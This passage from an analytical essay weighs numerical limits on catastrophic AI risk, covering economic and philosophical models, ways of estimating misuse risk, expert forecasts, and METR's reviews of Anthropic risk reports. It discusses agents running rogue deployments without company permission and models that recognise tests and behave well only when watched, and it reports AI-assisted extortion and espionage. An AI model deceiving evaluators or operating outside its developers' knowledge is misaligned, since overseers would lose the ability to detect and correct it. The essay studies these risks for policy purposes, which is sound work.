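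In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a runaway nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theoretical division, did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

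The number appeared much later, in a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. By her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations gave a figure slightly below that. The closeness of the estimate to the limit is a suspicious coincidence.

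Compton had told the story himself in a memoir three years earlier. There he wrote that unless Oppenheimer's team reached a firm conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, nobody must ever make them. This condition is closer to a demand for certainty than to a limit of three in a million.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* argues that Compton probably did set the limit, since he lived until 1962 and never disputed Buck's article. His silence is weak evidence, because people often leave mistakes in magazine articles uncorrected. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton never saw the calculations. No wartime document appears to contain the figure, which was most likely a recollection from 1959 and may have been Buck's misunderstanding.

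Bethe also denied that there had ever been any probability of ignition, calling it "simply impossible". Soon after the war, however, Time reported him telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely". The detailed report, dated 1946, found that energy would always escape faster than the reactions could replace it. But *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) points out that the report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Even when the laws of physics rule out a disaster, the people checking may still have some reason to doubt their calculation.

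AI Impacts calculates that if Compton did accept a chance of three in a million, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. He believed the project might prevent a Nazi victory, a much larger benefit than most technologies offer.

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when newspapers reported that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the Earth. One group, writing for the European laboratory CERN, calculated that the chance was below two in a hundred million, which it called a "safe and stringent" bound. The physicist Adrian Kent (not the Pentagon's General Glenn Kent) multiplied this bound by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would approve the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Starting from the accepted limits on radiation hazards, he proposed a limit of one in 10^15 a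 year, or one in 10^22 if future generations were counted. A second group first described its own bounds as comfortable, but in the final version of its report it declined to say what probability would be acceptable.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a co-author and physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate it before they build such a system, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper article archived by News Sniffer. The constant is an estimate of risk, not a limit, so a company could calculate it to be 10 percent and still have no rule requiring it to stop.

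The old figure has also changed in the retelling. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times the one in three million given by both the newspaper article and Horgan.

Engels and colleagues add a useful formula for developers who take the same chance repeatedly. If each new system has probability p of escaping control, and a new one appears every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

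**P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).**

If each new AI system carries a 1 percent chance of losing control, the chance of keeping control falls to half in about 34 years with a new system every six months, and in less than six years with one every month.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

An economist would object that all these limits consider only the harm. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Charles Jones, of Stanford University, begins with a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. It should continue as long as

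**δ × v(c) ≤ g,**

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth, the highest yearly risk worth taking is therefore 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent. With a risk of 2 percent a year, society should stop at once.

At a risk of 1 percent, it should start, then stop once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If someone's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

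| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones admits that the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". His second model avoids having to choose one. Society now makes a single decision, with an immediate chance of extinction, and the model gives the highest chance worth taking:

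**δ\* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI).**

U is the total welfare of everyone alive now and in the future, with later years counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10 percent or consumption immediately becomes infinite, a case Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
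|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent when γ is 2, because money can add only a limited amount to the value of a year of life. On the model's scale, a year at today's American income is worth 6 and a year with unlimited wealth is worth 7, so the gain is one seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1 percent.

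The benefit of longer lives isn't capped in the same way. If AI halves the death rate, the discounted value of the future rises by a third, which alone justifies a 25 percent chance of extinction. This is why the second and fourth columns of percentages hardly change between γ = 2 and γ = 3. For someone who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so a large enough medical gain can offset a large risk.

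Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the tolerable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, since extinction would sacrifice an endless future for a limited gain. For infinite consumption and γ = 3, Jones's lower discount rate reduces it from 2.6 to 0.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk instead rises from 27 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

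The 91 percent is the least convincing number in the paper. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and at a very low discount rate that growth outweighs everything else. In his simpler example, with a constant number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both calculations assume that AI is the only way to get the medicine and that nobody can make AI safer first.

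Jones acknowledges that waiting could be better if safety research would reduce the risk. He also notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and a model that counted it as worse would give lower limits. The results also depend on whose income is used, because poor people gain more from growth and could reasonably accept a larger risk than rich people.

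In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) rounded his results to "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, which fits the paper's figure for 3 but not the 4.9 percent for 2. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he calculates that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 percent of national income a year on reducing it. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

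### Bostrom and the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a much higher figure by leaving wealth out and concentrating on death. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone then had the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

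**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,**

which holds for any x below 97 percent.

Small changes to the assumptions have large effects. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. A discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses later in the paper, would lower the 97 percent to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are in the distant future. The limit also depends on how quickly extra years lose their value, just as Jones's limit depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Bostrom takes a mild rate of decline from health economics (γ = 0.26), which would make the limit in the simple case about 93 percent. With a γ of 0.9, it would be 30 percent.

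The 97 percent figure applies to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Few people would have to make that choice, because they could also wait while researchers made it safer. Bostrom spends most of the paper on whether to wait. In his model, about 2.5 percent of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by slightly more than 2.5 percent of its current value. If the risk is 20 percent today, it would have to fall below about 18 percent within a year. If a short delay could cut the risk substantially, a developer who launched at a 90 percent risk because it was below 97 percent would be ignoring a better option.

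Bostrom finds that the best delay is often short, from months to a few years. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system becomes available, when researchers can test it directly. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore hurry to build the system and then pause before releasing it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

All of this counts only people who are already alive. On that basis, a year's delay was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by about two percentage points. If future people count equally, a reduction of just 6 in a billion would be enough, because about 62 million people die each year and Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays could be best from this wider perspective.

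In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach. A critic thought it obviously should not be the basis for society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to people in other countries, let alone people who might live thousands of years from now. This describes politics accurately, but it doesn't make the narrow view right.

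Advanced AI might also protect humanity from other catastrophes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave this as a reason to accept a 2 percent chance of extinction, a limit he called his "Faust parameter". *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, likewise found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. This argument works only if the other dangers are large and AI would reduce them. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* denies that there is any looming threat against which superintelligence is the only hope. AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely before it made them less likely, so its protection might come too late.

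### Public opinion and consent

Pollsters seem to have rarely asked the public what chance of AI catastrophe it would accept. They more often ask whether people are worried or want regulation. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until scientists had proved it safe and controllable. The answers show that most people want a strict limit, but they don't put a number on it, because "safe" could mean a risk of one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

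Research on older technologies suggests which risks people are willing to accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr inferred from people's behaviour that they would accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones others imposed on them. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked a small group in Oregon directly. The participants thought many existing risks were too high, but tolerated more risk from activities that were beneficial, voluntary, familiar or under their control. Extinction by AI would be neither voluntary nor familiar, and ordinary people would have no control over it, so these findings suggest a strict limit. They aren't enough to set that limit as a number, especially since people find it hard to tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion.

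Häggström thinks the lack of consent is a problem in itself. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström objects that Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives might be at risk from a new model.

Häggström rejects the view that no chance of extinction is acceptable unless everyone agrees to it, because it would forbid almost everything. He suspects that crossing a street has more than a one-in-10^30 chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he would not object to a new AI model with a risk that small. Requiring everyone's consent would also let any one person veto any large project. He instead calls for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue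 and voters understand it.

A vote could settle who decides, but voters would have good reasons to disagree. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls with time, Bostrom's calculation implies that a very ill person with a 20 percent chance of dying within the year would gain nothing from a year's delay unless it removed the whole risk. A healthy 20-year-old, with a 0.07 percent chance of dying in that time, would gain if the delay lowered the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The result of a vote would favor one of them without showing that the other was wrong. Children and people not yet born couldn't vote.

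Häggström doesn't give a limit of his own, but he says that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages, and that developers should have to prove their systems safe. He also hesitates to rely on expected deaths alone. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But decision theorists still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. With large enough estimates of the future population, even a one-in-10^30 chance would mean trillions of expected deaths, and a limit on expected deaths would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street.

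### Per hour, per model, per century

The Pentagon once changed its estimates of the damage to Soviet industry by redefining industry. Changing the unit of a probability can similarly make a limit look stricter or looser, even when the risk is the same. Take a limit of one in 10,000 a year on the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people:

| Unit | The same limit in that unit |
|---|---|
| An hour | 1 in 88 million |
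| A day | 1 in 3.65 million |
| A year | 1 in 10,000 |
| An 80-year life | 0.8% |
| A century | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths | 800,000 a year, or 91 an hour |

An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1% over a century, using 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100, if the risk is the same every year and each year is independent. A company could truthfully advertise the same annual risk as one in 88 million per hour, while its critics could truthfully describe it as 800,000 expected deaths a year.

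The AI limit allows an hourly chance of catastrophe 11 times higher than aviation's one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, but about 450 million times more expected deaths. If a crash kills 200 people, an airliner at the aviation limit causes 0.0000002 expected deaths per hour, compared with 91 for the AI.

Limits set for each model are especially hard to interpret, because the total risk depends on how many models are released. A commenter on the forum post *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing* accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. If OpenAI released the only such model each year, this would match the limit in the table. If the industry released 20 equally dangerous models a year, the yearly risk would be one in 500, and the chance of extinction within a century would be 18 percent. Häggström makes the same point about Aaronson's 2 percent,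 which would cap the total risk if it applied to the whole development of AI. If every company applied it to every release, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

Expected deaths put the proposals on a common scale, though they ignore future generations and everything that AI might do to save lives:

| Proposal | Limit | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
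| Adrian Kent, for colliders | 1 in 10^15 a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Compton, as Buck recalled him | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Forum comment | 1 in 10,000 per model | 800,000 per model |
| Jones, 10% growth and γ = 3 | 1.9%, once | 152 million |
| Aaronson | 2%, in total | 160 million |
| Jones, 10% growth and γ = 2 | 4.9%, once | 392 million |
| Bostrom, simple case | 97%, once | 7.8 billion |

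Copying an hourly limit from aviation to AI would raise a further problem because a model, unlike an aircraft, can run in many places at once. A million copies running around the clock would work for about 8.8 billion hours a year. If each hour carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be almost nine a year. The limit would have to cover all the copies together, and once they can share the same flaw or cooperate, counting hours won't give the total risk.

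## Can AI risk be estimated well enough to compare with a limit?

Estimates of AI risk are accurate enough to show that a risk exceeds a very strict limit or falls within a very loose one. They can seldom show that a model meets a strict limit, because that takes evidence that something almost never happens, and current tests are bad at providing it. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between one in 2,600 and one in 16. That is too high if the limit is one in 10,000 and acceptable if the limit is one in five, but it doesn't show whether the risk meets a limit of one in 1,000.

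### From a model's abilities to a probability

Analysts of deliberate misuse begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they would need. They test whether the model can supply any of it, then estimate the uplift, meaning how much the model improves the attacker's chance of success. They also have to allow for safeguards and estimate the harm. For a single scenario, the expected number of catastrophes a year is roughly

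**N × b × s × h.**

N is the number of groups that try each year, b is the chance that a group gets the model's help despite the safeguards, s is the chance that the attack then succeeds, and h is the chance that a successful attack reaches the severity level. When the product Nbsh is well below one, it nearly equals the yearly probability of at least one catastrophe.

Analysts estimate the risk of loss of control in similar steps. They ask how likely it is that a model has goals its developers did not intend, that it would act on them, and that monitoring would fail to stop it.

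| Step | Available evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Past attacks | Who would try something that nobody has done yet |
| Ability | Benchmarks and expert testers | Whether the ability carries over to real conditions |
| Uplift | Trials with and without the model | Whether volunteers resemble attackers |
| Loss of control | Misbehaviour in tests and in everyday use | Whether a model that behaves well will go on doing so |
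| Safeguards | Attempts to break them | Flaws that the testers missed |
| Harm | Losses in earlier incidents | How far the damage spreads and how defenders respond |

The evidence is best for cybercrime because attacks are frequent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group was running an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

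These cases show what attackers can already do, but they are much smaller than the catastrophes defined in the AI laws. If all 17 organisations had paid the maximum ransom, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of California's $1 billion threshold. Analysts have to extrapolate from common, small attacks to rare, enormous ones. For an AI-assisted pandemic or an AI that escapes human control, they have few, if any, small cases to extrapolate from.

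Safeguards can also be weaker than their owners think. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. Anyone estimating b during that time would have relied on protection that was partly missing.

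Risk estimates can also miss scenarios that nobody has written down. A full estimate would add up the risk from every route to catastrophe, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### One scenario with ranges

In this example, which uses invented numbers, analysts want to estimate the yearly chance that criminals use a particular model to attack a power grid and cause at least $1 billion in damage. For each term, the analysts give a central estimate and a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value.

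| Term | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year (N) | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (b) | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds (s) | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that the damage reaches $1 billion (h) | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The central estimates give 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 catastrophes a year, or one every 200 years. Multiplying all the low values gives one every 25,000 years, and all the high values give 0.625 a year, more than 15,000 times the low result.

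The terms are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges, as Kaysen pointed out about the Pentagon's worst case in 1963. If the terms are independent and each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor (a lognormal distribution), the 90 percent range for the product runs from about one in 2,600 to one in 16, which is still a factor of 164. The range is wider if the terms tend to be wrong in the same direction, for example because a better model both attracts more criminals and helps them more.

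Suppose the limit is one in 100 a year. The central estimate, one in 200, is below the limit, but the average over the whole distribution is above it, at about one in 60, because the high values pull it up. There is also about a one-in-three chance that the true figure is above the limit. A law that capped "the estimated probability" without specifying which estimate would let the developer choose the one that passed.

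Better tests of the model would still leave a wide range of risk estimates. Even if researchers knew that the chance of a successful attack was exactly 5 percent, the estimates would run from about one in 1,400 to one in 28. Tests of the model's abilities cannot remove the remaining uncertainty, which is about criminals, safeguards and power grids.

### Attempts at a quantitative model

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose handling this uncertainty with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that influence it. When new evidence about one variable arrives, a computer updates the probabilities of all the others.

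For example, suppose analysts initially see a 50 percent chance that a model can run a phishing campaign (fraud by deceptive messages) without human help. Suppose also that a capable model would pass their test 90 percent of the time and an incapable one 20 percent. Passing would then raise the probability that the model is capable to 82 percent, and failing would lower it to 11 percent. Either result would also change the analysts' estimates of how many campaigns criminals will run and how much money they will steal.

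Jackson and colleagues work through the example of phishing, a sensible place to start because victims report losses and companies test their own staff with fake messages. They do not propose a numerical limit. Their network makes assumptions visible, so other people can dispute them one at a time, which is an advantage over a verbal rating. But someone still has to fill in the network's tables, and for rare catastrophes most of the entries would be opinions.

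SaferAI went further in December 2025 with nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its researchers divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts, along with language models acting as experts, translated scores on two hacking benchmarks into these quantities. The researchers then combined the estimates in a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from each range. They found that AI helped attackers in most scenarios, though in different ways. The weak point is the translation, because it involves guessing how many additional criminals a measured benchmark score implies.

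Researchers have measured uplift directly in biology. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the control group could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks, so AI gave no measurable advantage overall. Pooling the individual tasks suggested that AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a factor below 1 would mean that AI hindered people. The experiment was large and expensive, but it measured only one term of the formula, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

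### Expert forecasts

Where data are lacking, researchers can ask experts for estimates, preferably in a structured way that requires numbers and reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological risk in 2025, with 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4 percent if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

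This is probably the most useful kind of number now available, because it links a measurable ability to a probability and shows what precautions might achieve. Even the lowest of these figures is 300 times the British nuclear regulators' limit for accidents that kill a hundred people, though the forecast covers the whole world and the limit applies to a single site. But most of the same experts expected AI to reach that level on the test after 2030, and a follow-up suggested that a model had done so by April 2025. If specialists can be wrong by five years about when AI will reach a test score, their estimates of the risk of an unprecedented epidemic need a wide margin of error.

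Discussion doesn't reliably lead forecasters to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. Most of that eightfold gap remained after months of debate, even with rewards for persuasive arguments. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars does not settle which group to believe.

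Surveys have produced higher numbers. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics thought the survey's framing encouraged alarm, and a quick answer to a questionnaire is weaker evidence than a forecast that someone has had to defend.

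Henry thinks the exact probability matters little for deciding whether to study how AI systems work, and cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said the danger was plausible enough to prepare for whether its probability was 5, 50 or 90 percent. Any of those figures would also exceed nearly every limit that researchers have proposed, apart from Bostrom's 97 percent. So people can disagree widely about the size of a risk and still agree that it is too high. The disagreement matters more when a company estimates that the risk is near or below the limit, as Anthropic does.

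### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined Anthropic's risk assessments several times. In October 2026 it reviewed the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July.

Anthropic supports this claim with verbal ratings. It calls hidden, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for chances of 5 to 20 percent. If Anthropic meant the same, and "somewhat likely" meant 55 to 80 percent, the chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards could not contain would be between 1 and 9 percent. Anthropic may have meant a far lower chance, but a regulator would need to know how much lower to compare it with a numerical limit.

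Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

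The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. Their own reason was that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. This reason weakens with each more capable model and will probably stop applying, after which safety will depend on the safeguards and training that the reviewers trusted less.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the claim but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

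METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low, again partly because their abilities were limited. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research.

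A run of correct conclusions is weak evidence that a risk assessment method works. No Anthropic model has caused a catastrophe so far, so a company that rated the risk "low" in every report would have been right just as often. To learn whether assessors using the method can recognise a dangerous model, researchers would have to test them on one, perhaps by secretly training a flaw into a model and asking the assessors to find it.

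More access to company data doesn't always resolve the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data that Anthropic shared about how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence was still open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

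Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks this secrecy holds the field back. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. She also thinks the risk is hard to bound even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable. If she is right, an annual limit would cover a longer period than anyone can forecast with confidence.

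### What tests of behaviour can show

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It focuses on "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or permission. METR tested the agents' capabilities with open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure, and looked at benchmarks on which agents rebuilt complex programs that would take a person weeks. To judge how the agents might behave, it plotted past incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. In a later progress report, METR (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment.

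"Plausibly could" is a finding about what agents are able to do. Converting it into a yearly probability would also require knowing how often they try, and incidents give only a rough idea of that because they exclude attempts the company didn't catch.

Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in real use. In March 2026, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on this point. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

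A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of alignment if a model can recognise the tests. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and that tests would detect a misaligned model 90 percent of the time and never flag an aligned one. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1 percent. But if a misaligned model had an 80 percent chance of recognising the tests and behaving well, the same clean result would lower the figure only to about 8 percent.

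Even without this problem, checking that a system meets a strict limit would take many tests. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. That is feasible for a short, automated task but much harder when each run is a month of work by thousands of agents inside a company. The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which a catastrophe might happen.

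Researchers could instead examine a model's internal workings. Neel Nanda, who works on this at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that such methods can demonstrate misalignment, but in a passage that Henry quotes, he warns that "failure to do so tells us little". Most of the evidence in this field has the same limitation. One clear case of a model planning sabotage could show that the risk is above a limit, but going any number of weeks without seeing such a case would not show that the risk is below a strict limit.

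### Why developers use capability thresholds

A capability threshold lets a company act on the model's ability, the part of the risk estimate it can most easily measure before release, without estimating how many criminals there are. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define a tolerable risk and use it to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

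If the limit in the power-grid scenario is one catastrophe in 1,000 years, the yearly probability can be at most 0.001. With the central estimates for the other terms, the chance that an attack succeeds must then be no more than 1 percent, because 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The company could then make 1 percent its capability threshold, with no margin for error. But if the safeguards stopped only half of the groups instead of nine in ten, a model exactly at the threshold would carry a risk of one in 200, five times the limit. A capability threshold keeps risk within the limit only if the assumptions about everything else hold, and they can stop holding while the model stays the same.

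Actual thresholds are rarely this explicit. Jackson and colleagues collected companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, and Google's refers to enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but set no threshold. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

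They build on recommendations for intolerable risks that Berkeley researchers published in 2025, which cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to deception and discrimination. The researchers warned against relying on capability tests alone and said thresholds should also account for different threat scenarios and the harm each could do. They accepted that early thresholds would be imperfect, because data are scarce and AI is changing quickly, but preferred setting them in advance to waiting until after a disaster to set better ones.

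A model's abilities can be hard to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it, so a test of the model alone may understate what an attacker could get from it. The blog post on Anthropic's August report adds that the company's best tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

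### Marginal risk

Many thresholds concern marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. For example, Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The safety standards that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* follows instead define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The victims of an attack suffer the same harm even if another company's model would have helped the attacker almost as much.

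Marginal risk is also hard to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If attackers succeed 4 to 6 percent of the time with a model and 2 to 4 percent without it, the model could add anywhere from 0 to 4 percentage points. In Active Site's trial, the plausible range of effects included both hindering and helping the novices.

The result depends on the baseline too. If each new model is allowed to raise attackers' success rate by up to 10 percent over the best model already available, ten releases could bring the rate to 2.6 times its starting level without any company crossing its threshold. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would reveal the increase, but it would also count the previous nine models' increases against the company releasing the tenth.

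### Blast damage and the odds of catastrophe

McNamara's analysts had an easier calculation. They knew from two wartime bombings and a long series of tests how far the blast from a given warhead would destroy buildings, and they had maps of where Soviet citizens lived. They could also test missiles, though they left fire out of their calculations. They could not calculate how much damage would deter Soviet leaders, so McNamara chose a percentage, which gave them a definite problem to solve.

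For AI, the difficulty is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Legislators can define the catastrophe, but choosing a limit does not help analysts calculate how likely it is. McNamara could answer doubts about his missiles by buying more, because his staff could calculate how much the extra warheads raised the expected damage. An AI developer can add safeguards or delay a release, and either would probably reduce the risk, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

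## Would a numerical limit bind AI developers, and who could set it?

A numerical limit would make it easier to see when an AI developer had relaxed its standards, but it wouldn't stop the developer from relaxing them. Companies now write their own limits and judge whether they have met them, and they have loosened some of these limits as their models improved. A number would probably bind a company only if someone outside the company set it, checked the estimates and could stop the work. Experts surveyed on the subject firmly rejected letting companies set limits alone, but they didn't want governments to do it alone either.

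### Arguments for and against a number

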